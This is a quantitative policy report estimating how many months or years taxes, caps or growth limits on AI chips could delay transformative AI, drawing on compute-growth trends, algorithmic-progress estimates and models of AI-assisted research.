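# Can regulation delay transformative AI? How much time taxes and caps on AI chips could buy

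## AI chips, effective compute and the trajectory without regulation

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train and run their AI models on AI chips, which are processors built or bought mainly for that purpose. Some are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for computer games. Others are custom accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which cloud companies often design for their own use. AI chips are expensive physical goods, and only a handful of firms can manufacture the advanced ones. A government can therefore tax them, limit where sellers ship them or cap their production. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

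Taxes and caps on AI chips would leave AI developers with less computing power, or compute, than they would otherwise have. It is harder to estimate how much later AI would then reach a given level of ability. The level most often discussed is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people want to delay it so that safety research and institutions can catch up, while others see any delay as a loss of medicines and wealth. The calculation of how much delay is possible is the same under either view.

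### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. In training, the computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text or other data, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This takes a huge number of simple multiplications, and an AI chip does thousands of them at once. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry now uses as a yardstick, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The research group Epoch AI calculates that a thousand H100s working for two months at 30 percent of their peak speed perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is the same order of magnitude as the training run behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

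Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers test network designs, data mixtures and training methods in many smaller runs, which need a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The third use is inference, which means running the finished model to answer customers. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development.

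The same chips can largely do all three jobs, so a developer that runs short can choose what to cut back. It could protect its next big training run by cutting experiments, which would slow discoveries, or by limiting customers' use, which would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. So halving a company's chips need not halve its largest training run, at least for a while.

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, but real performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

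### Effective compute

More and faster chips are one source of AI progress. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, which this report calls algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date.

Suppose a developer trains a model this year on 10,000 chips. Next year it has 30,000 chips of the same kind, and its researchers have found methods that need half as many operations for the same result. Physical compute has tripled and effective compute has grown sixfold, so a run of the same length is worth 60,000 chips at this year's methods. Now suppose a tax had held the developer to 15,000 chips. With the better methods its run is worth 30,000, half of what it would have been but still three times this year's. The tax has slowed the developer down without stopping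 it. (The example assumes that methods improve just as fast when chips are scarce, which is doubtful, because experiments need chips too.)

### The forum exchange of December 2022

The question of how long a chip tax could delay transformative AI came up in nearly the same form a few days after the release of ChatGPT. On 5 December 2022 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, posted *Updating my AI timelines* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post had 50 comments, according to a listing on GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading the forum.

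Barnett, who had a reputation for late forecasts, moved the median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2047, with the most likely date around 2035. Barnett counted transformative AI as having arrived in the first year that gross world product grows by more than 30 percent, or when an event of similar significance occurs. Barnett now expected regulation to delay it by 3 to 10 years, down from 20.

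One commenter doubted that regulation would much delay the date when AI becomes an existential danger, but thought it might well delay AI's spread through the economy. Another found this surprising, since a tax on GPUs should fairly straightforwardly lengthen timelines. Someone then asked what level of tax would delay timelines "by even one year".

One participant said that a global surtax of 100 percent on GPUs and custom accelerators would make only months of difference, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Another would not name a rate, since everything depends on how fast algorithms improve, but saw a more than 10 percent chance that governments would impose controls drastic enough to cut the largest actors' effective compute by over 99 percent from the laissez-faire trajectory, the path that compute and capability would follow without limits. This participant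 conceded that such controls would be unprecedented, and said they would also slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less hardware to experiment on.

The two answers disagree less than their tone suggests, because the participants were mostly picturing cuts of very different size. They could have fully agreed on how much delay a given loss of compute causes. A surtax of 100 percent doubles the price, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets half the chips and loses one doubling of compute. A cut of 99 percent leaves a hundredth, a loss of between six and seven doublings. The 10 percent figure is a guess about politics, and its only support in the exchange is the thought that drastic controls would be justified if AI is both transformative and highly dangerous.

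One commenter pointed out that a flat tax causes a one-off delay, because it shifts the curve of compute growth to the right without changing its slope. Such a tax is a level cut, which divides compute by a fixed factor at every date. To get a delay that keeps growing, a government would need a growth cut, which lowers the rate at which compute grows, and this distinction matters for every instrument. The commenter had hoped that slowing chips and algorithms together would multiply the effect, but could think of few ways to slow algorithms beyond changing publication habits, tightening security, pausing research on frightening models and steering talent elsewhere.

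One participant pointed out that a tax does not apply in countries that do not levy it, and that a chip that only trains and runs AI models is much simpler to design than a GPU. A rival such as Bitmain, a designer of cryptocurrency mining chips that had moved into AI, could therefore design one and sell it where no tax applies. The estimate of "months" assumed a global surtax that covered custom accelerators, so this objection does not refute it, but it is a reason to doubt that any real tax would come close to the imagined one.

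### How fast compute grows when nobody limits it

Effective compute more than doubles each year, both in the largest training runs and in the world as a whole, even before counting improvements in algorithms. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth of compute in the most notable training runs at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, imply that the company's total compute has grown at about the same pace.

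| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4-fold | about 6 months |
| Compute in the most notable training runs, since 2010 | 4.1-fold | about 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2-fold | 10 to 11 months |

The last row is in dollars and should not be mixed with the others, since a dollar buys more compute each year.

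The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a January count that put the installed base, meaning all AI chips in operation, at 15 million H100-equivalents. It reported that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the chips sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Buyers take time to install chips, so about 16 million would have been running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

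The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, but the figures it cites are also consistent with slower growth. Spending by the large cloud companies grows about 70 percent a year and chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective, which together would multiply the stock by 2.2. Cumulative sales would therefore reach between 44 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

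Most of this compute is used outside the labs competing to build the most capable models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.00 million at Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million at SpaceXAI. The range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and uses such as recommending videos. The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, or about half of the total under the slower installation assumption.

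Frontier developers can outbid other users for chips, so they could keep growing for a while under a limit on the world's chips. If world compute had frozen at the end of 2025, the five could still have increased their compute about 2.6-fold by taking over everyone else's share, which is about eight months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace. This room for growth is shrinking even without a limit. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world's total triples. They hold 40 percent after two and a half years and around 80 percent after five. From then on, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

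### Reasons to expect slower growth without any regulation

These growth rates are unlikely to last until 2035, even without regulation. In an article with figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying chips for up to $1 billion takes about half a year, and a data centre at the $3 billion scale takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a developer also needs large power plants, which take two to three years, and at $300 billion the world needs new chip factories, which take four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time, the interval between planning a new model and releasing it.

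According to Epoch AI, investors make this worse because they will not commit to a thousandfold increase at once. They fund one step and wait to see what the resulting products earn before funding the next, and each wait is longer than the last. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times move the date to about 2035.

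From $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so most of those five years must come from the way the waits accumulate, and there is little data to support that part of the argument. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as much as it assumed. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, and a government in a hurry could presumably shorten other projects. More recent figures show no slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is roughly triple its 2025 budget, a faster rise than the 2.2-fold increase in the original argument.

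Money looks like a firmer constraint. Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing compute, continued fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Without that speedup, growth would slow but not stop, because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. Each doubling of compute would take longer, so a tax that sets developers back one doubling would delay them by more months than it does today.

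### When the milestone would arrive

Current forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, the date that regulation would postpone, differ by more than a decade. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because full automation is a more demanding milestone. But the forecasters also disagree about the nearer term, since Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance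 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029.

A forecast can serve as a baseline only if it leaves regulation out. The AI Futures Project's dates qualify because the project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Barnett's median of 2047 already included coordinated delays, so adding the effect of a chip tax to it would count some of the delay twice. The median also allowed for unrelated catastrophes and a 15 percent chance of being fundamentally wrong. With all three set aside, Barnett leaned weakly towards a date before 2039.

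The baseline date also affects which policies have time to work. If the milestone is due in 2027, most of the chips that will produce it are already running or on order, and a limit on new production that takes a year to pass and another to take effect comes too late to delay it. If the milestone is due in 2040, even a mild cut to growth has more than a decade to compound. A policy that cuts each year's growth multiple by 10 percent leaves developers with 90 percent of the compute they would have had without regulation after one year, and about 25 percent after thirteen.

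## How a loss of compute turns into months of delay

A one-off loss of compute delays a milestone by the time developers need to regain it. If effective compute doubles every four months, a policy that removes half of it keeps developers four months behind for as long as the policy lasts.

The general formula rests on two assumptions: developers reach the milestone once their effective compute passes some fixed amount, and effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year. After a level cut by a factor *k*, developers need *d* extra years, just enough for growth to cancel the division, so *g*<sup>*d*</sup> = *k*. Taking logarithms gives

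*d* = ln *k* / ln *g*

The formula does not include the amount of compute that the milestone requires, which is useful because nobody knows that amount. A level cut causes the same delay whether the milestone is two years off or twenty, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a 99 percent cut causes twice the delay of a 90 percent cut, even though it removes only nine more of every 100 chips.

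The world's physical compute grows 3.3-fold a year. On that figure alone, a 50 percent cut costs developers about 7 months, a 90 percent cut 1.9 years and a 99 percent cut 3.9 years. These delays are too long if methods keep improving in the meantime, because better methods help developers make up the loss. How much too long depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers disagree widely about that rate. (The arithmetic here assumes that scarce chips do not slow the search for better methods.)

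### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers infer it from the gains in capability that compute doesn't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training recipe stays the same and only the compute differs. The most capable models improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and the paper converts the unexplained gain into an equivalent amount of compute. By this measure, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold depending on which Llama generation is used for the comparison.

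*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The paper's estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

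The newest estimate is lower, at 2.5-fold a year. It comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and is a weighted average of four earlier results. Half the weight went to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the falling prices of openly available models to estimate a gain of about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate covers the compute needed to run a model, which was Tadepalli's subject, but a delay depends largely on the compute needed to train one. Another of the four results counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and found a gain of only 9 percent a year. Without it, the average would be about threefold.

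Anson Ho's personal best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than most published figures, partly because they largely miss gains from post-training, the later stage of training that, among other things, teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Ho also said the guess might change from day to day.

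Two estimates lie far outside this range, and neither fits the purpose here. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, tracks how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Imitators can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but does not advance the frontier, so a 60-fold rate is too fast for a milestone that no model has reached. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public recipes and data from 2019 to 2025 and measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. They gave several reasons to expect larger gains at the frontier, including that some improvements help only in large models.

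That leaves a range of roughly 2.5-fold to 10-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who can see methods that outsiders cannot, guessed about fourfold in 2025. The worked examples below use 3.5-fold, a reasonable middle value. The table shows the delay from a level cut at each rate, with physical compute growing 3.3-fold.

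| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Delay from a 50% cut | Delay from a 90% cut | Delay from a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 8.3-fold | 3.9 months | 13 months | 2.2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 11.6-fold | 3.4 months | 11 months | 1.9 years |
| 6-fold | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1.5 years |
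| 10-fold | 33-fold | 2.4 months | 8 months | 1.3 years |

The disagreement about algorithms has a limited effect on the delays, because they also depend on the logarithm of the growth rates. Moving from the newest estimate to Ho's guess makes algorithmic progress four times as large but shortens the delays by only about 40 percent. The choice of compute figure matters even less. If we use the 4.1-fold growth of the most notable training runs instead of the world's 3.3-fold growth, a 50 percent cut delays progress by 3.1 months instead of 3.4.

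### The two forum claims

The forum participant who expected a 100 percent surtax to make only months of difference was right, provided that the surtax halves compute. If effective compute doubles more than once a year, developers make up that loss in less than a year. Even without algorithmic progress, growth in physical compute would make it up in 7 months.

If the other participant's drastic controls cut the level of compute by exactly 99 percent, they would delay transformative AI by between 1.3 and 2.2 years, after accounting for algorithmic progress. That is far longer than the delay from the surtax, but modest for so large a cut.

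At today's growth rates, no one-time cut in compute could cause the 3 to 10 years of delay that Barnett allows for regulation. A three-year delay would require dividing compute by about 1,500, and a ten-year delay by about 40 billion, so delays this long have to come from slower growth.

### Cutting the growth rate

For a growth cut, it helps to separate the two sources of growth. Physical compute grows at a rate of ln 3.3, or 1.19 a year, and algorithms add ln 3.5, or 1.25. If the milestone needs *D* times today's effective compute, the wait in years is

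*T* = ln *D* / (growth rate of physical compute + growth rate of algorithms)

If *D* = 1,000, developers arrive after 2.8 years, since ln 1,000 is 6.91 and 6.91 / 2.45 is 2.8. If a policy halves the growth rate of physical compute, so that it grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, they arrive after 3.7 years, a delay of 11 months. If physical compute stops growing, they arrive after 5.5 years, a delay of 2.7 years.

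A thousandfold increase in effective compute is large but not absurd. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, rises with roughly the 0.45th power of training compute. A thousand times more effective compute would lengthen that horizon about 23-fold, from one working day to about a working month.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait for *D* = 1,000 with no limit | Added by halving compute growth | Added by ending compute growth |
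|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | milestone never arrives |
| 2.5-fold | 3.3 years | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 2.8 years | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.3 years | 7 months | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 5 months | 1.0 year |

A level cut shifts the curve of effective compute, while a growth cut makes the curve less steep, so the delay from a growth cut widens every year. To halve the growth of compute, a government would have to hold developers 45 percent below the laissez-faire trajectory after one year, 70 percent after two, 83 percent after three and 91 percent after four. The restriction therefore has to remove a larger share of compute each year. Its wording need not change, because a fixed ceiling on the total number of chips in operation removes a growing share if that number would otherwise keep rising.

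Cuts to compute growth cause more delay when the milestone is further off, because they lengthen the wait proportionally. If algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, halving compute growth lengthens any wait by about a third, and ending it nearly doubles the wait. For a milestone one year away, halving growth adds about four months and ending it adds only about 11. For a milestone 2.8 years away, halving growth adds about 11 months, roughly the same as a 90 percent cut in the level of compute. If the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, the wait without limits is 5.6 years. Halving growth then adds 22 months and ending it adds 5.4 years, while the 90 percent level cut still adds 11 months.

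The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built offers a rough check on the effect of a halt. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on it, and the researchers estimated that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing. Progress would continue at a little over half its usual speed, so the wait would be about 1.8 times as long. For comparison, the formula gives a factor of 1.95 with 3.5-fold algorithmic progress and 1.7 with sixfold.

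Halting compute growth delays the milestone but doesn't prevent it, because better methods keep reducing the physical compute it requires. If that requirement falls 3.5-fold a year, it shrinks a thousandfold in five and a half years. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if laws regulate only training runs above a certain size, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, until eventually developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

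Slowing chips and algorithms together adds more delay than the sum of the two separate delays, at least for growth cuts, so the forum participant who hoped the effects would multiply was partly right. With *D* = 1,000, halving the growth of compute adds 11 months and halving algorithmic progress adds 12. Doing both adds 34 months rather than 23, because each measure also slows the growth that developers would use to make up for the other.

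### Is there a fixed threshold?

The formula assumes that effective compute reliably predicts capability. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in method. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose nearly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. After the researchers corrected for models whose mix of size and training data wasted compute, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation within the families.

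If that flattening is real, each further gain in capability takes more compute than the last, so distant milestones have a larger *D*. A level cut still causes the same delay, which doesn't depend on *D*, but a growth cut causes a longer one. The researchers forecast what would happen if OpenAI's compute growth slowed after about 2028, as its own spending projections imply. AI capable of week-long tasks would arrive two years later if the trend is a straight line and seven years later if it flattens. Both delays are longer than the simple formula would give, because algorithmic progress in the researchers' model slows in proportion to compute.

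Multiplying compute by algorithmic gains is more doubtful, because it implies that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They retrained language models of an older design, the LSTM, alongside transformers, the design that replaced it after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured in logarithms, to two changes that save a larger share of compute at larger scale. So a developer that loses half its compute also loses some of the benefit of its methods.

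In an extreme case modeled in the appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, capability depends only on the square of training compute, so halving compute cuts capability to a quarter. But capability also grows with the square of compute, about 11-fold a year (3.3 × 3.3), so recovering the factor of four takes 7 months.

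That equals the delay from physical compute alone. If what looks like algorithmic progress actually comes from scaling up, the first row of each table applies. A level cut then causes about twice as much delay as in the 3.5-fold row, and if compute growth stops completely, the milestone is never reached.

The evidence for the extreme case is thin. It comes from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and Epoch AI notes that extrapolating them to frontier scale covers about five orders of magnitude. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from scale. Better training data is a more likely cause. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in model design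 cut it by a factor of 3.7. Halving compute therefore probably causes a delay of 3.4 to 7 months, and the lower half of that range looks more likely.

### Is growth smooth?

For a level cut, the only growth rate that matters is the one between the day developers would have reached the milestone without the cut and the day they actually reach it. Today's growth rate matters only because it helps predict that later rate. Developers will make up the loss quickly if AI is already speeding up its own development by then, and more slowly if the money for chips has run out.

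Growth rates have changed before. METR's figures, as Tadepalli reports them, show the time horizon of the best models doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, put the doubling time at about three months for 2025 alone. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose almost twice as fast. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none, but both measures suggest that progress sped up. If effective compute grew at twice the logarithmic rate in the tables, every delay from a level cut would be half as long.

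Spending on compute still shows no slowdown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts at 1.5-fold a year. With 3.5-fold annual algorithmic progress, a 50 percent cut in compute would then cause a delay of 5 months instead of 3.4. The delay would exceed a year only if effective compute grew less than twofold a year, so the forum's "months" would still hold if growth slowed considerably.

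Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of design, and they cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. A 90 percent level cut leaves developers with a tenth of the compute they would have had, so another jump of that size would make up the whole loss. If it came two months after the date on which they would otherwise have reached the milestone, the delay would be two months. If no such jump came for years, they would have to make up the loss with more chips and small refinements. The 11 months in the table are at best an average of such cases.

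## Whether algorithms keep improving when chips are scarce

The delays worked out so far assume that researchers find better methods at the same speed however few chips they have, which is doubtful because experiments need chips too. If a shortage of experiments slows research, a limit on chips delays AI by more than the simple formula gives. If AI systems take over the research and need few experiments, the formula may even overstate the delay. The estimates under these views differ by a few months for a one-time halving of compute, but can differ by decades for a complete halt in compute growth.

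### Research that depends on compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts on a model in which compute is the only input to research. Their law of algorithmic progress is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the factor by which better methods multiply physical compute, and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ, the research elasticity, measures how strongly the speed of research responds to experiment compute. If λ is 1/2, quadrupling that compute doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If β is 0, they get no harder to find, and the larger β is, the more past progress slows further progress.

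Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. More experiments raise it, and the using up of easy ideas lowers it. If *A* runs ahead of the experiments, its growth slows until the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. From then on,

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

In this model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, so its growth is proportional to the growth of training compute plus the growth of *A*. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, both terms are proportional to the growth of total compute. A policy that halves compute growth then also halves the growth of the time horizon, because it slows both the growth of training compute and algorithmic progress.

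The researchers' test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 is relevant to only one link in this chain. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation (R² = 0.906) before they corrected for wasteful mixes of model size and data, and 94.9% (R² = 0.949) afterward.

This supports the step from effective compute to task length. It doesn't show whether research slows when experiments become scarce, because methods hardly differ within a family. The assumption that compute alone drives research is still untested, and the researchers state that this assumption rules out rapid progress from software alone.

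In a forecast based on OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028 for commercial reasons. A cap that produced the same path would have the same effect. The slowdown delays models that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. Reaching 80 percent reliability on those tasks takes longer even without a slowdown, and the slowdown delays it by seven years.

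The baseline for these dates is a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Horizons have grown faster since, and the slowdown would not delay a milestone reached before 2028. The proportional rule is therefore more useful today than the dates.

The rule gives a modest correction for a level cut, such as a policy that halves all compute but leaves its growth rate unchanged. Developers keep their existing methods, so at first they are only 3.4 months behind. But with half the experiments they find new methods more slowly, and their methods gradually fall as far behind as their chips. The gap therefore widens towards 7 months, the time physical compute takes to double. At the current rate of algorithmic improvement, 3.5-fold a year, about half of this widening happens within 7 months if β is one, and within 13 months if β is one half.

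Slowing the growth of compute has a much larger effect. For a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute, halving compute growth adds a delay of 11 months if methods improve regardless of compute. If research depends on compute alone, the delay is 1.9 years with β at one half and 2.3 years with β at one.

### If experimental compute stops growing

A freeze shows most clearly what β does. Let *E* stay constant, and let *g* be the growth rate of algorithms when the freeze begins. The law becomes

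d*A*/d*t* = *g* *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. Moving the powers of *A* to one side and integrating gives *A*<sup>β</sup> = *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> (1 + β*gt*), so

*A*/*A*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + β*gt*)<sup>1/β</sup>

As β approaches zero, this becomes exponential growth, *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, and the freeze does not slow algorithms. If β is one, algorithms improve by the same absolute amount every year, so their percentage growth shrinks over time. The table uses *g* = 1.25, which matches the 3.5-fold annual progress in the earlier examples. Training compute is frozen too, so all growth in effective compute has to come from better algorithms.

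| β | Gain from methods after 2 years | After 5 years | Wait for a 10-fold gain | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12-fold | 525-fold | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.2 | 7.6-fold | 58-fold | 2.3 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 5.1-fold | 17-fold | 3.5 years | 49 years |
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 7.3-fold | 7.2 years | about 800 years |

The 800-year figure is not a forecast, since no one knows how methods would develop over such a long period. Even a tenfold gain, which takes less than a year without limits, takes about two to seven years under a freeze. For distant milestones, whether a freeze delays progress or effectively stops it depends on β.

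There is no good direct measurement of β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that ideas get harder to find in long-established industries from farming to semiconductors, and the few studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. The ratio λ/β is better known. Algorithms have improved about as fast as research inputs have grown, which implies a ratio near one, and Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. So β should be close to λ. Both are about one if doubling all research inputs doubles the speed of research, and lower if duplicated effort weakens that response. The bottom two rows are therefore more plausible than the top two, provided that nothing else in research grows while the chips are frozen.

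### AI as research labour

Research also needs people to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their law, giving labour a weight of about two thirds and compute one third. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. With those numbers, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including staff hardly changes the result.

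AI labour could change this a great deal, because if AI systems do the work of researchers, effective research labour can grow much faster than a company can hire. Under the weights in that appendix, algorithms grow in the long run at 0.95 × 0.67 times the growth rate of labour if compute is frozen. To keep the current 3.5-fold annual progress, effective labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year. Threefold growth in labour would sustain only twofold progress in algorithms, and 1.6-fold growth would sustain 1.3-fold progress.

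The extreme version of this case is a software-only intelligence explosion. Better methods produce more capable AI, which finds still better methods, and the cycle speeds up on a fixed stock of chips. In the frozen-compute formula, this corresponds to a negative β, which means the growing supply of AI labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At β = −0.5 and today's *g*, the formula reaches infinity after 1.6 years. Real progress would hit some limit first, but a cap on chips would have done little to delay it.

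*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that, for such acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The index is based on the work of Ho and colleagues, and one point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The available data suggest a smaller effect. Staff at Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. The best estimates from early 2025, when the index was 16 points lower, showed no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, and even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. The gain per point has probably been rising, though, so this 14-month average may understate the effect of the newest models. The paper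 does not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the same feedback after full automation but starts from faster software progress, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. It leaves out bottlenecks in compute and data for simplicity, so it is useful for understanding how an explosion might unfold when chips are plentiful, but not when they are scarce.

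AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Under a cap, a chip that is running an AI researcher can't also run its experiments. More efficient models would ease this conflict, but adding a million AI researchers would still take chips away from experiments.

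### Delays under Gan's progress law

Between research that depends on chips alone and research that barely needs them lies a law from the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier laboratory's progress as

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) (*xK*)<sup>ε</sup>

*F* is capability, *K* is the laboratory's total compute, and *x* is the share of compute it uses for capability research. The research elasticity ε is one half, and compute doubles every six months. φ(*F*) represents AI's help with research and rises tenfold over the period. This help is multiplied by compute, so more capable AI makes each chip more productive but does not replace chips.

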